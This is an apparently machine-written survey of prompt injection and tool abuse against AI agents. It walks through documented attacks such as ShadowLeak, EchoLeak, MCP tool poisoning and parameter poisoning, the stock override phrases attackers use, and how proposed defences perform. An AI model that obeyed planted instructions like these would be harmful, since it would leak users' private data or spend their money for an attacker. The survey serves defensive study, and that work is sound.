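# Prompt injection and tool abuse in AI agents, and why defences against them differ from reliability guardrails

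## Agents, tools and text from strangers

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading input, choosing an action and receiving the result until the task is finished. It acts through tools, which are software for jobs such as searching the web, opening a file or sending mail. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model act against the wishes of its user or developer. Security researchers call it tool abuse when the model then uses tools that the user connected for honest work to send mail or spend money on the attacker's behalf.

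Companies now sell such agents to the public. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) recalls that the team had never before given software access to its inboxes, calendars and a command line and let it run unattended. OpenAI followed later that month with Dots, at first only for subscribers paying $100 a month. It opened them to the $20 plan on 2 December, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar events, according to Parvez (2026) in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*.

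### How the loop works

A language model's only input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its only output is a prediction of the next token. Software adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

In an agent, the sequence begins with the developer's instructions and a description of each tool, followed by the user's request. The model continues from there, and when the task needs a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request that gives the tool's name and arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, so ordinary software outside it recognises the call, carries it out and adds the result to the end of the sequence. The next round then begins. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, sort tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something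 outside the agent. Simple agents use a single model for planning and for the individual steps, while some others divide these jobs between two models.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant with access to a user's mailbox and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, John Doe. The model writes a call to `calendar.read` with today's date. The software fetches the entries, perhaps a budget meeting at ten and a dentist's appointment at four, and adds them to the sequence. The model then writes a call to `email.write` with the boss's address and a summary of the day. The software sends the email and reports success, and the model writes a message to the user saying that the job is done.

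Several people have now written parts of that sequence. The developer wrote the opening instructions, the user wrote one sentence, and anyone who sent the user an invitation could have written some of the calendar entries. Text that someone other than the user or developer could have written is untrusted content.

Suppose a stranger wrote one of today's entries. It looks like a meeting, but its description field also contains an instruction for the assistant to send the schedule to a second address. The user makes the same request as yesterday. `calendar.read` works correctly and adds the stranger's words to the sequence. If the model follows them, it writes another correctly formed call to `email.write`, with the stranger's address as the recipient. The software carries out the call because the user gave the assistant permission to send mail, so the stranger needs neither a password nor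 a flaw in the mail program.

### Labels without a boundary

Developers' software adds role tags to the sequence that mark each part as the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. Training then teaches the model to rank these roles and to treat tool output as information, not as instructions to follow. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence and the ranking is a learned tendency, so nothing checks where a token came from before it influences the next one.

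Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well that tendency holds. They wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags. They then trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to recognise which tag surrounded a passage. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probes could learn only how the tags affected the model's internal activity.

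The team next ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. For the model's own reasoning, the probes gave the correct role, "reasoning", an average probability of 85%. That average was 83% when the team removed every tag. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85% again and the "user" role got only 2%, so the probes' results depended more on how the text sounded than on how it was labelled.

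Ye and colleagues found the effect seen in the gardening conversation in other models too, and linked it to how often attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes measured the least confusion about roles, and 70% of the time when they measured the most.

A model can read an injected instruction without obeying it. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injections in a web page, most of the models they tested followed them 0–2% of the time, though gpt-oss-20b did so 26% of the time. A less familiar form of attack raised the rate to 56–70% on every model. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised known attacks and had not learned to identify whose text they were reading. If they are right, a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

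### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The calendar entry is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrives in material that the agent reads. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker's text enters through the agent's own input box. Kim and colleagues separate the two by the attacker's access. An external attacker cannot send input to the agent and can only alter what it may later retrieve, while a user-level attacker can write into its input. The distinction is less clear when a user copies a passage from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot, because the victim then enters the attacker's text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues drop the distinction and call all of these attacks prompt injection.

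Jailbreaking is a different kind of attack, in which the user tries to get something from the model that its developer trained it to withhold. The security organisation MITRE defines it in the entry *LLM Jailbreak* as inducing a model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviour.

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, which the programmer Simon Willison objected to in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). He defines prompt injection as an attack that requires software to join a developer's trusted text to untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model, which requires no such joining. The web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves these definitions. Usage still varies, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when it imitates a more privileged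 role.

The most important question for defence is who wants the bad outcome. The user wants it in a jailbreak, but in the calendar case the user is the victim and has made a harmless request, so a filter that screens users' requests for bad intent will find nothing.

### The name and where its analogy fails

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, would follow an instruction inside a passage it had been asked to translate, instead of translating it. It did so even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", the term still in use. The phrase had already appeared in a tweet that May, the same month the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI.

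Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by inserting whatever a visitor typed, such as a username. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it, which may delete a whole table of records. Programs built on GPT-3 joined their instructions to other people's text in the same way. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

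Parameterised queries prevent this in databases. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and supplies the username separately, so the database treats it as a name even if it looks like a command. Willison hoped language models could similarly take instructions and data in separate fields. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already did, and that injections in the data field still worked. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks within a fixed format, but someone soon found a way around that too.

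By 16 September, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to do the same reliably for prompt injection. The following April, he added a note to his original post saying that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now warns developers against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, that the comparison is dangerous because it leads people to expect the same fix. A database engine executes instructions and stores data as separate operations, but a language model only predicts the next token, so it has no separation between instructions and data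 for a parameterised query to enforce.

David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into using its privileges for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to keep models out of jobs that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The probe results of Ye and colleagues are what we would expect if he is right, though his judgement is about current models and doesn't prove that all possible models share the problem. He also points out that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches had pushed the industry towards safer defaults, and he fears that prompt injection will lead to similar breaches.

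In early demonstrations of prompt injection, the attacker wrote directly to the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described attacks that don't require this and named them indirect prompt injection. They pointed out that an application which retrieves web pages or documents also retrieves any instructions other people have left in them, and they compared processing retrieved text to running a program of unknown origin. They tested the attack on Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on their own GPT-4 applications. Bing Chat had a sidebar in Microsoft's browser that could read the page on the screen, and text on that page could steer the model while remaining invisible to the user.

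In early 2023, before such products were available, Greshake and colleagues also predicted attacks in which a personal assistant follows instructions in an email, looks up private data and sends it off. By October 2025 the wider field of agent security had grown enough for Kim and colleagues to gather 128 papers on it, 51 of them presenting attacks and 60 presenting defences.

### Accidents and attacks

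Greshake and colleagues mention reports that search results had accidentally triggered hostile replies from a model, and they ask what someone could achieve by doing this on purpose. Intent separates an attack from a reliability failure, because an attacker chooses the input for what it will make the agent do.

The calendar assistant might misread a date and send the boss tomorrow's schedule by accident, and a second run may well get it right. But the stranger's entry will still be in the calendar on the second run, and the stranger chose its wording because it works. In describing Muse, Sheasha distinguishes the mistakes any agent will make from attacks, which will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Meta therefore designed the system to assume that the agent may be under attack, and it offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single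 user.

A low error rate is also less reassuring when someone is attacking the system. If an assistant mishandled one calendar entry in a thousand by accident, most users would rarely notice. But attackers can search for wording that triggers the error and put it in every invitation they send. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, acknowledged in October 2025 that prompt injection was still unsolved and that adversaries would spend significant time and resources on it. Willison (2025) quotes Stuckey in his series *Prompt injection* and gives that effort as the reason to distrust guardrails that work most of the time, writing that 99% is a failing grade in application security.

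## Attacks hidden in what the agent reads

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker first puts text where an agent is likely to find it. Later, a user makes an ordinary request, and the agent reads the text while carrying it out. The model treats the text as part of the task and writes a tool call that serves the attacker. In the calendar example, the stranger only had to send the invitation, and the user's request for today's schedule triggered the attack.

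Eito Miyamura demonstrated an attack much like this in September 2025, shortly after OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to other software. A calendar invitation could make ChatGPT leak the victim's private email, according to Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails*. The attacker needed to know only the victim's email address.

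### One attack from start to finish

*ShadowLeak*, by researchers at the security company Radware, documents a similar attack in more detail. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect the agent to their Gmail accounts, and a single email could make it leak private information from the rest of the mailbox.

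The attacker first sends the victim an email about a company restructuring. The agent reads its underlying text, so the attacker can hide instructions from a human reader with tiny or white-on-white lettering. The victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

The attack starts only when the victim asks for something that leads the agent to the email. In Radware's example, the user tells Deep Research to go through the day's messages for information about a new-employee process. The agent finds a genuine message from the personnel department, containing an employee's name and home address, and the attacker's email. The attacker's instructions look relevant to the request because they are presented as a step in a personnel process.

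The agent then opens a web address on the attacker's server, and its request carries the employee's details. Any request for a page sends information to whoever runs the server, so an agent that can browse may leak data even if it has no permission to send email. In this case the request came from OpenAI's servers and not from the user's computer, so an employer's network monitoring couldn't catch it. The user saw no sign of it either.

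Radware reported the weakness on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware says its final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests, while OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which prints a matching email, reports a 50% success rate in testing with the request about new employees. Radware had several variants of the email, so the two figures may not be for the same text. Neither company gives the number of runs. Radware presents the attack as a demonstration and names no victims.

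### Who can write where

Radware points out that the same approach could work through other sources Deep Research reads, such as calendars, shared drives, team chats and code repositories. These sources differ in who can write to them and in what the agent can usually do after reading them.

| Where the text is | Who can put it there | What the agent can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and calendar invitations | Anyone who knows the user's address | Search private messages and files, send mail |
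| Web pages | The site's operator, and often people who post comments or listings | Summarise and recommend; in a browser agent, also act on sites where the user is logged in |
| Documents | Anyone who can share or submit a file, such as a job applicant | Summarise, rank or approve, and sometimes search other files |
| Code repositories | The project's maintainers and contributors, and often anyone who reports a problem | Edit code and run commands on a developer's computer |
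| Images and screens | Whoever controls some of what the agent sees | Extract text from the picture; in an agent that operates a computer, also click and type |

A mailbox is an attractive target because strangers can write to it, it holds private information, and its owner has often let an agent send messages as well as read them. The attacker can choose the victim and guess what that person is likely to ask the agent about.

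A web page gives the attacker less control over who reads it. Anyone can publish a page, but an agent has to find it, so some attackers also manipulate search results. Attackers can also place text on someone else's site, though this is less common in the data so far. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) worked out who wrote 12,075 injections on public web pages. Site operators wrote 81% of them, people supplying content such as job postings wrote 18%, and people commenting or posting on forums and social media wrote about 2%.

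AI systems often make decisions about people based on documents those people wrote. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, collects earlier cases of hidden instructions, including job applicants who put them in their CVs and researchers who put them in academic papers to get favourable reviews. Such instructions can corrupt a model's judgement even if it has no tools that send data or spend money.

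Fewer people can usually write to a code repository, but a coding agent can do much more damage because it runs commands. Many projects now include a file called AGENTS.md, where maintainers write instructions for these agents. In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* on agents that ran malware because of one of these files. A coding agent can't ignore every instruction in AGENTS.md, since the file's purpose is to give instructions. It would need some way to tell whether the person who wrote them could be trusted.

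Text in a picture can get past a filter that checks only a page's written content. Unit 42 found a scam page that drew hidden instructions as an image, which some AI systems can read through text recognition. The page also hid instructions in ordinary text and in code that ran only after the page had loaded, so the attacker needed only one of these methods to work.

### From commands to correspondence

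Early injections were often blunt orders to disregard previous instructions and do something else. According to OpenAI, an attacker could add direct instructions for visiting agents to a Wikipedia article, and models with no training on such attacks would often follow them. As models became less susceptible, attackers turned to social engineering, the kind of deception fraudsters use on people.

Radware's failed attempts show why. Its researchers first wrote an email that plainly told the agent to send personal information to an outside address, and the agent recognised the request as malicious. They then claimed that a user had asked for the transfer, but this also failed. The email that eventually worked resembled a colleague's follow-up to a meeting. It mixed the harmful instruction with ordinary office tasks, such as finishing job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department.

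A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find little in such an email. OpenAI says products that screen incoming text for malicious instructions don't usually catch these attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Judging Radware's email correctly would require knowing whether the victim's company really used the personnel system the attacker described.

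The injections counted so far on the public web are much cruder. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of them tried to replace the model's current task, and 43% also used language typical of jailbreaks. But they searched for 3,963 known phrases and variations, most of which give a model new orders. The search would probably have missed an injection that read like a business email, so the 99% applies only to attacks this method can find.

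Unit 42 describes most of the injections it has seen on the web as social engineering, but it uses the term broadly enough to include text that merely declares the model to be in "god mode" or "developer mode". Such text is much cruder than a plausible email about personnel records. The best evidence for the shift therefore comes from attacks on ChatGPT, where attackers have had to get past a model that refuses obvious injections. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT still fail because the model refuses, but it publishes no figures.

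### Demonstrations against commercial products

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an early demonstration of data theft from a widely used workplace assistant. An outsider's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's messages and files, leak internal information without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it had affected no customers.

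EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both began with an email, but the data left by different routes. Radware explains that EchoLeak leaked data when the user's interface displayed content the attacker controlled, such as an image. Loading an image sends a request to the server hosting it, and that request can carry data. A company can reduce this risk by limiting which sites its interface loads images from. That restriction wouldn't have stopped ShadowLeak, because the agent opened the attacker's address itself, and Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could visit.

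Researchers have since concentrated on browsers with built-in agents. Around the start of July 2026, the security company LayerX disclosed an attack called BioShocking, in which a single web page led the agent to act as if it were playing a game. In controlled tests, six AI browsers and extensions, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Claude's browser extension, copied the user's login details and sent them to the attacker. According to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*, OpenAI fixed Atlas, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act and three smaller companies didn't reply.

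A month later, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity Labs presented a group of attacks it calls PleaseFix, which worked against agents in five browsers. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that attackers could use PleaseFix to steal information, take over accounts and control a user's device. The attacker could plant the text in an email, a social media post, a calendar invitation or a web page.

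A browser normally prevents one website from reading what the user has open on another. An agent that works across all of the user's tabs can carry information between sites because it has the user's access to each one. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that the attacks crossed between logged-in tabs. Asking the user for approval didn't reliably stop all of them. Zenity told the affected companies about the individual weaknesses, and its research didn't confirm widespread criminal use.

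Some attacks on agents don't use prompt injection. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, discusses four findings from about ten days in July, including poisoned memory, and argues that they share a single flaw. In one, Manifold Security showed that a hostile browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The hostile extension imitated a click on one of Claude's nine built-in tasks, and Claude's extension didn't check that a person had clicked. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently.

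Manifold's attack needs a hostile extension on the victim's computer and doesn't depend on text that the agent reads. Its direct cause is an ordinary programming error, since conventional software can check whether a click is genuine. To the victim, the result may look the same as that of BioShocking or PleaseFix, but fixing the error wouldn't prevent either of those attacks.

### Injections on the public web

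The largest published count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which left the 12,075 injections mentioned above, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding two sources that scan computers connected to the internet brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

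Most of these had little to do with theft. In the combined collection, where categories overlap, 8,894 injections were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. There were 4,093 meant to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract information, and nine of those targeted only the developer's instructions to the model. Site owners who didn't want AI companies collecting their pages evidently wrote many of the injections. Such text can still be prompt injection, but a count that includes it is a poor measure of crime.

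The researchers also tested whether the injections worked by giving 13 models pages containing 100 of them, in four formats, and asking for summaries. The small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML code, which can show that the injected text is hidden from human readers. Part of that difference is misleading, because the longer HTML versions exceeded some models' limits and caused errors in 20% of runs. In six runs, a model correctly identified the injection but still followed it.

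An attacker can do much less with a summary than with a mailbox or a payment tool, so these rates don't measure how often an agent with such tools would do harm. They also cover only text on public pages, because Common Crawl excludes private mail and most social media.

For its own report in April 2026, Google searched the same archive. It looked for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results and then checked them by hand. Like Khodayari and colleagues, it found pranks, attempts at search promotion and efforts to keep AI agents away. It also found a small number of injections intended to steal data or delete files, but they were simple, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

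Google reported that injections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the starting number, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The security company Forcepoint, whose findings appear in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, it saw the same wording on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections. Many of those injections were defensive, so site owners copying one another could explain much of the repetition.

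Unit 42 used data from its parent company's security products instead of a public archive, and it published individual cases but no overall count of pages. In December 2025 it reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an AI advertisement checker approve it. One page contained 24 separate attempts. Unit 42 considers the advertisement the first reported malicious injection against an AI advertisement checker. It knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a checker in actual use.

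### Pages that try to make agents pay

Some criminals have tried to get agents to send them money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from Zscaler, another security company, describes a website disguised as documentation for a Python software package. The attacker filled the page with search terms so that it would appear when a developer, or a developer's agent, looked for help with the package. Hidden text presented a $3 payment as a routine step in getting a licence key. The page also offered payment by cryptocurrency and showed a fake key afterwards. Zscaler traced similar sites through ten code repositories belonging to the same attacker.

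This attack has the same four stages as the email attack, but the user asks about a programming problem and the final tool call is a payment. An agent could easily mistake the fee for a real cost of finishing the work. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits that users set for their agents.

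Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and tested it on the page with 26 models. Four made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used no real money. They deliberately set no spending limit, which made the test harsher than one a well-configured product would face. The result shows that some models would make the payment if nothing outside the model prevented it.

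They also examined a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site told AI systems to treat it as the official one. Whether a model accepted the fake could depend on what else it had read. None of the 26 models accepted it when the researchers also supplied the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it saw the page alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw the page alone.

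Real criminals built these pages, but that doesn't show that any agent fell for them. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't have proved that an agent made it.

Zscaler, Google and Unit 42 do not identify any person or company that lost money or data because an agent obeyed a planted instruction. This is only weak evidence that such losses are rare, because victims may not notice them. A victim of ShadowLeak would have received the report they asked for and seen no sign on the screen that the agent had sent an employee's address to an attacker.

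## Attacks through tools, tool descriptions and memory

In ShadowLeak, the attacker misused permissions the victim had already given Deep Research. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, which security engineers knew about long before language models existed.

### The original confused deputy

The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler should write its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, the operating system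 confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to it and let the compiler overwrite the records.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because customers sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories, and the billing file wasn't the only one that needed protection. He recommends capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and give permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them.

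The calendar assistant has the same weakness as Tymshare's compiler, but it is harder to fix. The compiler received the customer's file name separately from the name of its own statistics file, so engineers could attach different permissions to each. The assistant, however, reads the boss's address and the stranger's in the same sequence of text. David C therefore advises developers to assume that a successful injection could do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

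### A tool the task did not need

The simplest way to abuse an agent's tools is to make it take a step its task doesn't need. In one demonstration, researchers used a malicious Google Calendar entry to attack an agent that could both read the calendar and run code on the user's computer, although reading a calendar doesn't require running code. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) recounts the attack in a March post on tool annotations and warns that a single injected instruction can be enough to make an agent with an unrestricted command line leak data.

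Current models resist the best-known attacks of this kind fairly well. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models without added defences on three benchmarks that put malicious instructions in web pages, files and other tool results. The models resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks. But two of those benchmarks date from 2024, and Ye and colleagues found that resistance to familiar injections may not carry over to new ones.

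### The right tool with the attacker's argument

An attacker can also change one detail of a tool call without changing the agent's plan. Suppose the stranger's calendar entry says that the boss has a new email address. The assistant reads the calendar and sends one email, as the user asked, but the email goes to the stranger. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*. The attacker controls some text that the agent reads, such as a review or a note on a bank transaction, and the agent makes the expected tool call with a recipient, amount or location that the attacker chose.

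The researchers built 144 pairs of test cases on AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents on banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. The cases in each pair share the same user request, but only one includes the attacker's text. The attacker can't alter the request, the tools or protected records, such as a saved payee. An attack succeeds if the agent executes a tool call containing the value the attacker wanted.

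Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 93.06% of cases on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and in 57.64% on GPT-4o. In the paper's banking example, the agent sends money to the attacker's account even though the correct payee record is unchanged. Neither model is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the rates may not hold for stronger models.

Forbidding outside text from ever supplying an argument would stop these attacks, but it would also prevent a lot of useful work. If the user asks an assistant to pay a bill that arrived by email, the amount has to come from the email. A defence must therefore decide, for each request, which text may determine which value. Most of the defences in the study were designed to catch injected instructions or changes of plan, and they were much less effective against a changed argument.

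| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks (Qwen3.6-27B / GPT-4o) | Tasks completed without an attack (Qwen3.6-27B / GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.1% / 57.6% | 90.3% / 81.9% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 72.2% / 52.1% | 91.7% / 83.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 69.4% / 59.7% | 92.4% / 84.7% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with the request masked and compares the tool calls | 79.2% / 43.1% | 86.8% / 79.2% |
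| AttriGuard | Replays steps to see whether outside text caused a call | 73.6% / 46.5% | 86.1% / 76.4% |
| IPIGuard | Uses a graph of how the task's tool calls depend on one another | 47.9% / 67.4% | 70.8% / 81.9% |
| DRIFT | Sets limits on calls and arguments, then checks for deviations | 39.6% / 37.5% | 86.1% / 79.9% |
| CaMeL | Takes the plan from the user's request and applies policies to data | 0.7% / 2.1% | 43.8% / 39.6% |
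| AuthorityFlow | Checks which text may determine each argument | 9.0% / 5.6% | 82.6% / 73.6% |

On GPT-4o, more attacks succeeded with Spotlighting or IPIGuard than with no defence. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but with it the agent completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks.

AuthorityFlow, the researchers' own defence, first divides each tool result into pieces by origin, so that a field the bank maintains is separate from a note that anyone could have written. Before checking the arguments of a proposed tool call, it uses the user's request and the tool specifications to fix which pieces may establish which facts. It then traces each argument back to the facts and text behind it. The call goes ahead only if the text supports every fact and comes from a source allowed to establish it.

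Checking the source mattered more than checking the support. Attacks on Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 62.5% of the time without the source check and 28.5% of the time without the support check. This makes sense because an attacker can easily write a sentence that supports the false value.

However, blocking a bad call doesn't finish the user's task. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B with AuthorityFlow completed only 27.1% of tasks. Adding a repair step, which proposes a new value and puts it through the same check, raised this to 58.3% without letting more attacks through. Wang, Ma and colleagues don't report testing AuthorityFlow against an attacker who adapts to it, so its 9% may be optimistic.

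### How a stranger's description reaches the model

In parameter poisoning, the attacker's text arrives in a tool's result. A tool's description can also carry an attack, because agents increasingly use tools that their own developers didn't write. Many agents connect to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July that its main software kits were getting close to half a billion downloads a month, though one developer can account for many downloads.

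Under MCP, a company that offers a calendar tool runs a program called a server. The agent's software, called the client, requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema listing the arguments the tool accepts. The client adds this information to the model's context and sends the server any tool calls the model writes.

The model can learn what an unfamiliar tool does only from its description. But whoever runs the tool's server writes that description, and the model reads it alongside the descriptions of every other tool. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions in the description. These can affect how the agent uses somebody else's tool, even if the agent never calls the attacker's tool.

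The protocol's current specification leaves much of the protection to the client. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also requires clients to distrust annotations, a server's labels for its tools (such as "read-only"), unless they trust the server. The March post on annotations acknowledges that a server could label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. It adds that most clients trust a server because the user chose to install it.

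The Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* also uses the term "confused deputy", but for a narrower problem, in which an attacker can exploit a server that passes requests on to another company's service and gain access without the user's consent. Tool poisoning doesn't depend on that flaw.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that used a tool description. It connected an agent to two MCP servers. One was trusted and let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

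*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) explains that that second tool had a harmless description when the user approved it. The next time the attacker's server started, it supplied a different description, with instructions about how to send WhatsApp messages. Invariant Labs calls such a change a rug pull. Some clients showed users a tool's description at the start but didn't notify them when it changed. The protocol allows a server's list of tools to change.

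When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message, it replaced the recipient with the attacker's number and added the user's chat history. It never called the fact-of-the-day tool, so isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer wouldn't have helped. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the agent had the user's access to the messages and sent them through WhatsApp.

The client asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, with the stolen history out of view to the right. A user could approve it without noticing anything wrong. This is also parameter poisoning, because the user wanted to send a message and the attack changed its recipient and contents.

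Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. This attack was harder, and the researchers had to adapt their text to the format of the tool's result. They suggest that training may have taught models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. Invariant Labs gives no success rate for either experiment.

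In the same month, the security company Trail of Bits published *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), which describes another attack that relies on a tool description. The description makes the model forward the whole conversation to the attacker when the user types a common phrase. An attacker could also make the tool wait until something valuable appears in the conversation, such as an access key for another service.

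### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark of tool poisoning, with 1,348 test cases built from 353 real tools on 45 working MCP servers. For each case, the researchers put one poisoned description in the model's context with the server's genuine tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool calls it wrote. The attack succeeded if the model tried to carry out the harmful action through one of the genuine tools. They tested 20 model settings, counting Qwen3 with reasoning on and with reasoning off as separate settings.

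| Model | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% |
| Phi-4 | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.5% with reasoning, 23.7% without |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.6% with reasoning, 17.2% without |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8% with reasoning, 14.0% without |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.1% with reasoning, 5.1% without |
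| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% |
| Mistral | 8.3% |

The average attack success rate was 36.5%. Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in every size of Qwen3, which supports this conclusion. The evidence on model size is weaker, because Qwen3-14B was less vulnerable than Qwen3-8B, and the largest Qwen3 model was less vulnerable than Qwen3-32B.

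Attacks meant to change an argument in a legitimate tool call succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks meant to make the agent call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for what the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. Adding stock injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, raised the average success rate by less than three percentage points.

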